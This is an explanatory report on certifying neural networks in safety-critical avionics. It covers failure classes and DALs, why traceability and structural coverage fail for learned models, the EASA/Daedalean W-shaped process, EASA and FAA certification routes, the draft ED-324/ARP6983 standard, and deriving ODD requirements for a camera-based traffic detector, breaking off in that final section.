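# Design assurance for neural networks in safety-critical avionics

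## Why neural networks do not fit existing avionics rules

Design assurance is the planned, documented work that the supplier of an aircraft system does to give a regulator confidence that it has found and corrected its development errors. Aviation standards also call it development assurance. Suppliers have practised it for decades on avionics, the electronic equipment and software aboard aircraft. The methods assume that engineers write down what the software must do and programmers then write code that does it.

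To build a neural network, engineers collect examples, such as photographs of runways with the runway outlined, and an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers match the examples. Manufacturers want neural networks on board because they can do tasks that programmers have struggled to code by hand, like spotting a small aircraft in a camera image. But nobody writes the network's behaviour down step by step, and much of the usual evidence depends on such a description. Two joint projects of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, both titled "Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks" (CoDANN), made an early attempt to supply other evidence. The evidence they had to replace belongs to the existing scheme, which starts from the harm a failure could do.

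### From the severity of a failure to an assurance level

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular for large aeroplanes, divides failures into five classes by severity. An applicant lists the ways a function can fail and classifies each by its worst effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be. It also leads to a design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that sets how much assurance work the developers must do. The last column below shows the DAL for each class, as given in the encyclopedia entry *AC 25.1309-1*.

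| Class of failure | Typical worst effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
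| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure of one in a billion from an overall goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each be fatal, and divides the goal equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

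The rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely, so designers duplicate equipment. If two independent computers each have a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

This arithmetic does not apply even to ordinary software. A pump wears out at random, but a programming error is present from the first day and appears whenever the triggering input arrives. If both computers run the same program, it appears in both at once. Safety analysts therefore do not assign software a failure rate. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in *AFE 87*, the report of a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, describe the treatment as purely qualitative, with analysts assuming that work done to the right DAL is enough to keep design errors from causing the hazard. EASA made the same point when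 Airbus objected to treating assurance levels as safety objectives. It replied that, for development errors, a target such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process, such as DAL A.

For a simple device, the FAA still accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection. In a complex, integrated system, engineers either cannot list all the states or cannot run enough tests to cover them. To show a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence, assuming a constant rate, a supplier would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Suppliers fill this gap with evidence about how the system was developed, which neural networks weaken.

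### From requirement to code to test

Three documents describe most of the process. ARP4754B, which the standards body SAE International issued in 2023, covers the aircraft and its systems. Under it, engineers define functions, assign DALs, and divide the requirements between hardware and software. DO-178C (2011) then covers the software, and DO-254 (2000) covers the electronic hardware. RTCA, a US standards organisation, publishes both, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes equivalents under its own numbers. Much of the literature on neural networks refers to ARP4754A, the 2010 edition of ARP4754B.

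Regulators recognise all three as means of compliance, which are methods they accept for showing that a rule has been met. None of them is a law, and an applicant may propose another method. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* describes the software standard as containing objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows they have been satisfied.

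Suppose a system requirement reads, "The system shall sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up." Software engineers refine it into a detailed requirement that names the two input signals and the output. A programmer writes one line of code that switches on the horn if altitude is below 500 feet and the gear is up. A tester writes test cases from the requirement, not from the code. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, describes the links between requirements and code as running in both directions, so every requirement must lead to code and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement.

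Now suppose the programmer also left in a branch that silences the horn when a maintenance switch is on. No requirement mentions the switch, so no requirement-based test sets it. All the tests pass, and the aircraft carries a function nobody wanted. Structural coverage analysis is meant to catch this. The team runs the requirement-based tests and records which parts of the code they exercise, and the branch shows up as code that never ran. The team must then find out whether a requirement is missing or the program has behaviour nobody specified, the two explanations that *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) gives for such a gap.

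The DAL determines how thorough the measurement must be. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, level E software needs no testing, level D needs tests against the requirements, and level C tests must also execute every statement. At level B, the tests must also take each decision both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which, as *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, requires showing that each condition can independently change its decision's outcome. The horn needs three test cases: low with gear up (warning), high with gear up (silence), and low with gear down (silence). Comparing the first case with the second isolates the effect of altitude, and comparing it with the third isolates the effect of the gear.

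DO-254 has a hardware version of the same check, called elemental analysis. Redman and colleagues regard this pairing of requirement-based tests with a full view of the internal structure as the basis for claiming both that the item does what its requirements describe and that it does nothing else.

### Weights, training and the frozen model

A neural network consists of simple computing nodes in layers. Each node multiplies the outputs a₁ … aₙ of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function f:

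output = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

A common choice of f, the rectified linear unit, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of an image, and the last layer produces the output. A toy network with 3 inputs, three middle layers of 6 nodes and 2 outputs has 102 weights. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) gives a figure of around 100 million parameters for an object detector working on 12-megapixel images.

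In supervised training, developers supply inputs paired with correct answers. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. "Offline" means that all this happens before the aircraft enters service. The developers then freeze the weights and place them under configuration control like any other part of the design. Redman and colleagues expected the first uses in commercial aviation to be limited to offline training, and both CoDANN projects assumed the same limit.

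### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a camera system that must alert the pilot to other aircraft replaces the horn. The code that runs its network is a short, simple set of loops that multiply, add and compare. A reviewer can trace those loops to a requirement to compute the network correctly, and DO-178C works well for that purpose. But the same loops could run a network that finds runways. Only the weights make this network find aircraft, and no weight corresponds to a requirement. Engineers can extract and print the weights, as Redman and colleagues note, but the printout does not describe intended behaviour, and nobody can trace it back to the requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, list the same obstacle from the perspective of three manufacturers, Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace.

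A condition such as "an aircraft in view" cannot be defined as exactly as "below 500 feet", because no one can write down which arrangements of pixels count. Developers define it by choosing and labelling images, so the dataset becomes part of the specification. Redman and colleagues judged a training set an inadequate substitute for a specification, because it may be incomplete and may not resemble the inputs the system will meet. The system's needs must also be stated independently of the dataset, because otherwise there is no standard by which to call the dataset wrong. Human review, on which the existing process relies heavily, is somewhat less effective for neural networks, because changes to an image that a person cannot see can alter a network's output.

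Structural coverage fails because it is too easy to achieve on a neural network. In an ordinary program, a given input takes one path through the branches and leaves the rest unexecuted. A typical network applies the same multiplications and additions to every input. The only decision may be whether the activation function outputs zero or a positive sum, and a single image will usually produce both outcomes somewhere among thousands of nodes. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that one test case can yield 100% coverage. The measurement would be accurate but nearly worthless, because unwanted behaviour in a network does not sit in a separate branch that testers could find unexecuted. Researchers have proposed metrics that count activated neurons instead of executed code, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares several of them.

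*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from the French-led research group DEEL, warns more generally that where existing standards can still be applied to machine learning, following them may miss the intent of certification. Here, a supplier could file a perfect coverage report without learning anything about unintended functions.

Redman and colleagues do draw one analogy with the old practice, comparing the pruning of a trained network to the removal of dead code. Developers often prune a network by deleting weights that contribute little to its output, sometimes more than 90% of all its weights. The analogy is loose because programmers remove dead code for serving no requirement, while developers prune weights for having little effect on the output. Pruning could therefore leave in place a small set of weights that strongly affects the output on one rare, unwanted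 input.

A trained network usually gets some of its test examples wrong. Redman and colleagues quote Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, who say in a paper on automotive software that designers must assume a network will periodically fail. This makes it harder to justify the practice, described earlier, of leaving software out of the probability calculation because its developers worked to the right DAL. It also weakens the case for running identical copies on separate computers, since copies of one network will make the same mistake on the same picture.

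How well the existing rules fit a neural network depends on how critical the system is. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) identifies fine-grained traceability and structural coverage as the points of conflict, but it addresses how to deploy DAL D systems under the existing standards, without new regulation. Level D does not require structural coverage, which is the hardest objective to apply to a neural network. The difficulty grows at higher DALs, where a failure would do more harm. Redman and colleagues call the present guidance "necessary but insufficient", and that seems right, because the loops, the processor and the surrounding system still need the usual evidence, but that evidence is not enough for the learned behaviour.

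The industry collectively reached much the same view. EUROCAE's working group WG-114 and SAE's committee G-34, which bring manufacturers and regulators together, set out to write a standard for artificial intelligence in aviation. EUROCAE's *New working group* promised a statement of concerns about the existing standards within six months of the group's creation, but the document took considerably longer, appearing in spring 2021 under two numbers, ER-022 and AIR6988. Under its SAE title, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), it is a 61-page review of whether the software, hardware and system standards are compatible with a typical machine learning project. Under its EUROCAE title, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), it is described as a "gap analysis" meant to explain how and why those standards "cannot be reliably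 used". Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, in Aviation Week, reported the conclusion that the existing standards are inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance.

Five years later, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still describes a mismatch between machine learning's trial-and-error process and standards that expect documents at fixed stages. It cites a literature review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality.

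### EASA, Daedalean and the W-shaped process

EASA writes common safety rules for civil aviation in the European Union and certifies aircraft designs. Daedalean, founded in Zurich in 2016, was developing camera-based systems for pilots and eventually for autonomous flight, and had partnered with the avionics makers Honeywell and Avidyne to bring these systems to market. EASA needed a real product to reason about, and Daedalean needed to know what evidence would satisfy a regulator.

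Their first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera-based landing guidance system as its example. It concentrated on learning assurance, the part of design assurance that covers data, training and the performance of the trained model. A second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a system for detecting other aircraft as its example. It covered what the first had left out: moving a model from the training machines to flight hardware, explaining its outputs, and fitting it into a safety assessment. An appendix on graphics processors stayed confidential until January 2024, when EASA announced the release on its *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) page.

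EASA (2021) credited the first project with showing that neural networks are feasible in safety-critical applications. That is a strong conclusion, because the project did not certify any system. The second report includes a disclaimer that its contents are not binding advice and create no expectation of approval. One of the two parties also had products to sell. Still, EASA drew on the work for the draft guidance it released for public comment in April 2021.

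On 5 January, Destinus (2026) announced that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs, about 225 million US dollars. Aviation Week's *Destinus Acquires Perciv AI, Deepening Vertical Integration* describes Destinus as a European missile and drone startup. Destinus promised to continue the civil work, though it made Daedalean's former chief executive head of its military programmes.

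The most durable product of the collaboration is a diagram. Engineers usually draw development as a V. Requirements descend the left arm from aircraft to system to component, implementation lies at the bottom, and verification climbs the right arm back to the aircraft. CoDANN stretches this into a W, with a verified model at the central peak and flight hardware still to come. Cima and colleagues describe these steps, which for the traffic detector would look as follows:

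1. Requirements management. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from those of the whole system, using the ordinary system-level process.
2. Data management. The team collects, processes and labels images to suit the requirements, and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Learning process management. Before training starts, the team settles its performance measures, the network designs it will try, its strategy for choosing among them, and the machines and software it will train on.
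4. Model training. Developers train candidates on the training set, compare them on the validation set, and repeat until one model comes out best.
5. Learning process verification. The team runs that single model on the test set, which has played no part so far, to estimate performance on new images and to find cases where the model fails. Using the test set freely to pick among models would spoil the estimate.
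6. Model implementation. Engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware, which usually differs from the machines used for training.
7. Inference model verification and integration. They check that the converted model has kept its accuracy and stays within its limits on execution time and memory.
8. Independent data and learning verification. A separate check establishes that the team used the data correctly throughout, and that the data match the conditions named in the requirements.
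9. Requirements verification. Engineers verify the complete system against its original requirements, as they would for any other.

Steps 2 to 5 and step 8 are new. Instead of tracing each requirement to lines of code, developers trace it to a dataset and a performance measure, then test the model on unseen data to see whether it meets the requirement. This addresses the first of the two classical claims, that the item does what its requirements describe. The W has no dedicated step for the second claim, that the item does nothing else.

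## Choosing a certification route

An applicant, the supplier seeking approval, must first agree with the regulator on what evidence will count. Following the W-shaped process is not enough by itself to get a neural network approved. At the end of 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has a general rule in force for neural networks aboard aircraft, and the industry standard that should eventually serve both is still a draft. Applicants therefore agree on the means of compliance with the regulator for each project. What they can get approved depends on the function's DAL, the network's authority over the aircraft, and how the network learns.

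### AI Levels 1 to 3

EASA grades a system's authority using AI levels, which are separate from the DAL. Its Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024) defines the levels by who decides and who acts. The last column below applies those definitions to the traffic detector from the previous section.

| AI level | EASA's description | What the traffic detector would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Mark another aircraft on the pilot's display |
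| 1B | Assistance in choosing decisions and actions | Suggest a left turn, which the pilot may fly or ignore |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Fly an avoiding turn to help the pilot reach a goal the pilot has set |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Share the goal of staying clear with the pilot and work out with the pilot how to reach it |
| 3A | Decisions and actions by the system, safeguarded by a human | Choose and fly the turn while a person at a distance stands by |
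| 3B | Unsupervised decisions and actions | Choose and fly the turn with nobody supervising |

At Level 1 the pilot makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2 the system may select and carry out actions, but the pilot can override it at any time and remains accountable. At Level 3 the system has full authority, which EASA expects to raise new questions about accountability. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for systems that analyse information in the background without interacting with a user or contributing to a decision.

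The DAL depends on the harm a failure could do, so a high AI level does not imply a high DAL. A Level 1A display that pilots rely on heavily could need DAL C, while an unsupervised function on a small drone over empty land might need only DAL D. EASA uses both the AI level and the DAL to decide which of its objectives a project must meet.

### What EASA accepts now

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper replaced a 2021 edition that covered only Level 1. It lists objectives and, where EASA already has a method in mind, an "anticipated" means of compliance. One of its worked examples is the CoDANN landing system. EASA warns that the guidance is not definitive and that following it does not guarantee approval.

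The most important limit in Issue 02 is on criticality. An ML constituent is one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run. For supervised learning, EASA will initially accept an ML constituent only if it has no items at DAL A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm looks for patterns in unlabelled examples, the highest level it will accept is DAL D. EASA considers the methods for unsupervised learning even less mature, especially those for bounding a model's error on new data. Issue 02 leaves reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to a later edition.

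Under ARP4754B, a supplier can sometimes develop an item to a lower assurance level than the function it serves when an independent item guards against its errors. EASA does not allow this reduction for items within an ML constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that the supplier must develop the network with the full rigour of its assigned level, even if it is a small part of a larger system.

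The concept paper has no legal force, but EASA can make the paper's objectives binding on an applicant. Where the certification specifications do not adequately cover a new feature, EASA can issue an extra requirement called a special condition. It issued one for machine learning in April 2022, after companies had proposed neural networks in certification projects. That special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), supplements CS-23, the specifications for small aeroplanes. Its central requirement is that the applicant show compliance with each applicable objective in the 2021 concept paper and plan the development accordingly.

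To justify the condition, EASA named only explainability and the ethics-based assessment as subjects that CS-23 did not cover adequately, yet the condition also imposes the data and training objectives. EASA held no separate public consultation on the condition because it had already consulted on the concept paper for ten weeks.

Within a single project, EASA can achieve much the same with a certification review item (CRI), a document that records an open issue and how the applicant will resolve it. A Level 2 function would need either a CRI that invokes Issue 02 or a new special condition, because the 2022 condition refers to the edition that covers only Level 1. Large aeroplanes have separate specifications, CS-25. According to an unsigned background note to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said the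 agency has been updating its special conditions for them too.

### What Proposed Issue 03 would add

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Issue 03 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, Level 3, and symbolic AI (programs that draw conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules). EASA (2026) calls it the final concept paper under its current AI roadmap, which dates from 2023.

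mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes two ways to oversee a Level 3 system. A person may intervene remotely when the system raises an alert, or an independent system may do the monitoring in place of a human. The post also describes a proposal called "net safety benefit", under which an EASA board could reduce the required assurance level by one grade if an applicant can show that an AI system makes operations safer overall. EASA would not permit this for the most catastrophic failures, and it would set a minimum assurance level.

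If that proposal is kept in the final text, a function that now needs DAL B might qualify at DAL C, where EASA already accepts supervised learning. But an applicant cannot count on that yet, and the proposal would not allow neural networks at DAL A.

### Rulemaking and the EU AI Act

EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA presents the NPA as its response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

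Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 applies these requirements to aviation indirectly, by amending the basic regulation on civil aviation so that the European Commission must take them into account when it makes detailed rules about AI safety components. The requirements will therefore reach avionics suppliers through aviation rules, and EASA will remain in charge of certification.

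The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the EU AI Act's high-risk obligations. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. They apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned, to AI in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I. Both dates are fixed, so late technical standards will not postpone them automatically.

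The Omnibus also extended the duty in Article 108 to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* notes that the Omnibus's recitals call this a technical correction and leave aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures unchanged. The delay probably helps EASA more than it helps avionics suppliers, because EASA has more time to finish the rules that will actually bind those suppliers.

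Those rules are still incomplete. NPA 2025-07 sets out a general framework for data-driven AI, and EASA promised a second NPA in 2026 to apply it to each aviation domain (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from initial airworthiness to ground handling. The second NPA had not appeared by 10 September 2026, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described it as a future step. Comments on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses.

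Issue 02 is the sensible basis for planning a project that starts now. EASA names it in its terms of reference as the foundation of the new rules, so evidence organised around Issue 02's objectives is most likely to remain useful.

### The FAA's route

EASA writes general guidance first and then applies it to products, while the FAA takes individual products through its existing process and plans to develop broader guidance from the results. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards first" and the American one "applications first".

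The FAA set out its strategy in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which contains seven principles. The agency will keep to established methods unless they are clearly insufficient, and rely on industry standards where it can. It wants to begin with narrow, low-criticality functions, such as DAL D advice to pilots, and to gain early experience in lower-risk settings, such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and build the system.

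Another principle is to distinguish "learned" AI from "learning" AI. A learned model is trained offline and frozen, so the aircraft carries the same model that the FAA examined. A learning model continues to adapt in operation, so evidence gathered before a change may not apply afterwards. The FAA's first approvals will concentrate on learned models.

Whether the FAA counts a model as learned depends on when learning stops, regardless of the training method. A model trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen therefore counts as learned, although it falls outside EASA's Issue 02. An applicant with such a model could at least open a discussion with the FAA while EASA's guidance on reinforcement learning remains a draft.

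The FAA and the applicant hold that discussion through an issue paper, a document in which they settle a question that existing guidance does not answer. FAA Advisory Circular 20-166A describes the general procedure. Collins Aerospace has used it for a small neural network that recommends cruising levels to pilots. The applicant starts with a white paper that describes the network, its intended use and its operational design domain (ODD), the stated ranges of conditions in which it is meant to work. The white paper also explains how the developers gathered the data and trained the model, and gives test results against the requirements. The two sides then agree on a means of compliance, and the FAA records it in an approved issue paper.

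This route lets a supplier begin without waiting for new rules, but the supplier learns what the FAA will accept only through negotiation. Some general expectations have emerged from the FAA's technical meetings with industry. Applicants should define requirements for the following properties and show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output;
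- how the model behaves inside and outside its ODD;
- the statistical error to expect in use;
- the level of confidence in the model's output;
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

EASA asks about many of the same properties, but it also sets objectives for how the team manages its data and training, and for human factors and ethics. A supplier that wants to sell on both sides of the Atlantic may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicating the work would probably make machine learning too expensive to use on aircraft. They work for manufacturers that would pay the extra costs, and they give no figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

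They recommend that the two regulators accept each other's findings under the existing US-EU aviation safety agreement, and that both publish more detailed issue papers and CRIs for common uses. In the meantime, they advise suppliers to build modular ML components that can meet whichever regulator's requirement is stricter. Neither regulator has so far relaxed its requirements for a network placed inside a larger conventional system.

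### The draft joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

The joint committee of EUROCAE's WG-114 and SAE's G-34 catalogued the gaps in the existing standards and is now writing a new standard to fill them, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The aim is a single text that both EASA and the FAA accept, as they accept DO-178C for software. Once published, it would still need formal recognition from each regulator, and both have reservations. EASA wants it to reflect a wide range of practical experience and to continue covering both aircraft and air traffic services, while the FAA objects that it emphasises the development process over the deployed model.

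The draft is built around the ML constituent, which the committee treats as a single entity for assurance. Its boundary shows engineers where to start and stop using the machine learning process. Slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) divide constituents into two categories by their relation to an "item", the unit of software or hardware to which DO-178C or DO-254 applies:

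- **Category 1: the constituent contains items.** In a traffic detector, one program might prepare the camera images, a graphics board might run the network, and another program might filter the detections. The constituent would contain all three items.
- **Category 2: the constituent is part of an item.** A large navigation program might use a small network for one calculation. The constituent would be the network and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs, and the rest of the program would remain conventional software.

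In either category, engineers continue to use the existing standards for the aircraft, its systems, and ordinary software and hardware.

The first edition covers only offline supervised learning, up to DAL C, for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It leaves out information security and human factors, so even a finished standard would not replace EASA's guidance on those subjects. For ground-based air traffic systems, which have their own assurance scales, the draft goes up to software level SWAL 2, which EASA's Issue 02 excludes.

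The committee has repeatedly needed more time. SAE's first ballot closed on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. Comments can concern anything from a typing error to the whole approach, so their number is a better guide to the amount of work than to the depth of disagreement. EUROCAE held its own consultation from 1 August to mid-September. In August 2025 the committee was planning another SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026.

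The June date passed, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The target for the companion reports on use cases, supporting information and reinforcement learning was 30 June 2027. If those dates hold, the first applicants will use the standard for six months without the committee's worked examples. A supplier can already use the draft to organise its work, but basing a 2027 approval on it would be risky, because regulators can formally recognise the standard only after it is published.

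### Why DAL A and B remain outside

EASA says it set its limit on supervised learning because it has little operational experience with the new guidance and still lacks means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels of criticality. The standards committee's draft sets a similar limit. It requires the applicant to carry out the usual hazard assessment first, and the applicant cannot use the standard if the result is above DAL C. SAE International and EUROCAE describe this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Another reason for it is that the committee works by consensus, and its members could not agree on initial guidance for DAL A and B.

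The earlier calculation about failure-free operation shows how much the need for experience grows from one level to the next. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, and the failure rate is constant. The fleet would have to fly without a single failure for the following times to show with 95% confidence that the rate is low enough:

| Class of failure | DAL | Highest allowed rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
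|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | about 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | about 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | 10,000 years |

Regulators do not require this demonstration for software. Judging by the numbers, though, a service record could soon add real support to the development evidence at DAL C. At DALs A and B, almost all the confidence would have to come from methods that EASA considers unfinished.

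Bezzecchi and colleagues report the lack of agreement but don't name the members who wanted A and B included. Companies working towards autonomous flight, as Daedalean was, presumably have the most to gain. With no pilot to catch it, an error in detecting traffic or finding the runway could be hazardous or catastrophic. Helicopter makers also have an interest, since Bezzecchi and colleagues hope for systems that detect unexpected obstacles and automatically recalculate a safe path. EASA's plans are another reason to include A and B, because its Level 3 guidance will have limited use on passenger aircraft while the most critical functions remain closed to neural networks.

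The exclusion still allows networks on large aircraft, but only for functions whose failure would be major at worst. A supplier can leave the decision to the pilot, or give the critical function to conventional equipment and use the network for something less important. Both choices cost money, and the second is impossible when no conventional program can do the task, which is often why the supplier wanted a network.

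The limit at DAL C may also prevent some safety improvements. EASA (2026) acknowledges that some AI applications reduce risks in ways that conventional methods cannot, but a rule based only on the consequences of failure does not account for this benefit. The proposed net safety benefit would partly correct this. The limit is still reasonable for now, because the existing process has no established way to show that a network does nothing unintended, and the consequences of missing unintended behaviour are worst at DAL A and B.

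The following table shows the routes open at the end of 2026. The FAA does not use EASA's AI levels.

| Learning method | DAL | AI level | EASA | FAA | Draft ED-324/ARP6983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, frozen | C or D | 1 | Concept paper objectives, through a special condition or CRI | Issue paper, with low-criticality functions first | In scope |
| Supervised, frozen | C or D | 2 | Issue 02 objectives, through a CRI or new special condition | Issue paper, with low-criticality functions first | In scope, except human factors |
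| Supervised, frozen | C or D | 3 | Draft guidance only (Proposed Issue 03) | Issue paper, with low-criticality functions first | In scope, except human factors |
| Unsupervised, frozen | D | 1 or 2 | Issue 02 objectives, through a CRI or new special condition | Case by case | Out of scope |
| Unsupervised, frozen | C | 1 or 2 | Not accepted under Issue 02 | Case by case | Out of scope |
| Reinforcement learning, frozen | C or D | Any | Draft guidance only (Proposed Issue 03) | Case by case | Out of scope; separate report due June 2027 |
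| Any method, frozen | A or B | Any | Not accepted under Issue 02 | No agreed guidance | Out of scope |
| Any method, still learning in service | Any | Any | No accepted route | Outside the first approvals | Out of scope |

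## Writing requirements for a learned function

Once a supplier has agreed on a route with the regulator, it writes down what the learned function must do. It has to do this before anyone collects images, because a team that starts from its images tends to require only what those images contain. EASA expects the supplier to start with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system and how. From this the supplier derives requirements on the system, then the ODD, then requirements on the ML constituent and on the data.

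### The traffic detector and its two uses

The traffic detector in the earlier sections is a Daedalean product, which Cima and colleagues describe in detail. It uses a forward-looking camera on the aircraft's nose to detect aeroplanes, helicopters and drones. It supplements, but does not replace, conventional equipment such as the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works only if the other aircraft carries compatible equipment. The camera can also find aircraft that lack this equipment.

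Each image measures 4,290 by 2,800 pixels. Ordinary software masks any visible part of the aircraft itself, normalises the colours, and cuts the image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. Covering the whole image takes at least 9 × 6 = 54 tiles. For each tile, the network outputs boxes around possible aircraft, each with a category and a confidence from 0 to 1. A tracker, also ordinary software, links the boxes from successive images. About once a second, the system outputs a list of tracked aircraft, with the category, size, relative position and time to collision of each. It also outputs a status message about its own health.

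In the pilot advisory use, the tracks appear on a cockpit display, with symbols that differ from those for TCAS traffic. The pilot may also get a small cut-out of the image, to help find the other aircraft by eye. In the fully autonomous use, the tracks go to a flight computer. The advisory use falls under EASA's AI Level 1 and the autonomous use under Level 3. Cima and colleagues give both the same operating conditions:

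| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Flight rules and weather | Daytime visual flight, in weather clear enough for it |
| Time of day | 1 hour after sunrise to 1 hour before sunset |
| Altitude | From 300 feet above ground to at least 15,000 feet above ground and 25,000 feet above sea level |
| Pitch | −30° to 30° |
| Roll | −60° to 60° |
| Field of view | 66° high, 220° wide |
| Minimum detection distance | 10 metres |

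Both uses can share one operational design domain (ODD), but they may differ in required performance and design assurance level (DAL), because only the advisory use has a pilot who may still see an aircraft that the detector missed.

The concept of operations must also include scenarios in which the system works badly. When the light fades, for example, the detector reports that its performance has dropped. A pilot can then rely on scanning the sky, but an autonomous aircraft needs another way to restore its safety margin. EASA wants representatives of the end users, here pilots, to take part in planning and testing, partly because they know which of these scenarios are realistic.

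### From operating conditions to the ODD

EASA calls the operating conditions for the whole system its operational domain, and uses "operational design domain" (ODD) only for the ML constituent. Engineers divide the system's functions among its parts and decide which parts will use machine learning. They then work out what each operating condition means for the inputs to those parts.

The table above gives a minimum distance but no maximum, so the engineers must derive one. If the pilot needs 30 seconds of warning and two aircraft approach head-on at 120 knots each, they close at 240 knots, or 123 metres per second, so the detector must find the other aircraft about 3.7 kilometres away. If three cameras share the 220-degree view equally, each degree takes up just under 60 pixels, and an aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan appears about 9 pixels wide. The system's 3.7-kilometre condition therefore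 becomes a 9-pixel condition for the network, because the network never receives a distance.

The ODD also contains parameters that nobody needs at system level, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Some ranges depend on other parameters. For example, a drone half a metre across covers less than half a pixel at 3.7 kilometres, so the maximum distance has to be shorter for drones. In exceptional cases, a range may be wider in the ODD than in the operational domain, because training on extra conditions can improve the model.

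A team may also narrow the ODD to the conditions in which the network meets its requirements. The aircraft will still fly through the excluded conditions, so the system has to recognise them and respond. This is feasible for limits on altitude, pitch and roll, which the aircraft measures independently. It is much harder for limits on another aircraft's distance or category, which the system knows only if it has already detected that aircraft. For example, excluding white gliders against white cloud would improve a supplier's test results without making the system any better at detecting those gliders.

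### Three requirements and a bad one

EASA expects requirements on the ML constituent to cover safety, information security, function, operation and interfaces. Operational requirements include monitoring the ODD, detecting out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the data for which the team established the model's performance) and recording data for later analysis. The three examples below use invented numbers and go from system requirements down to data requirements.

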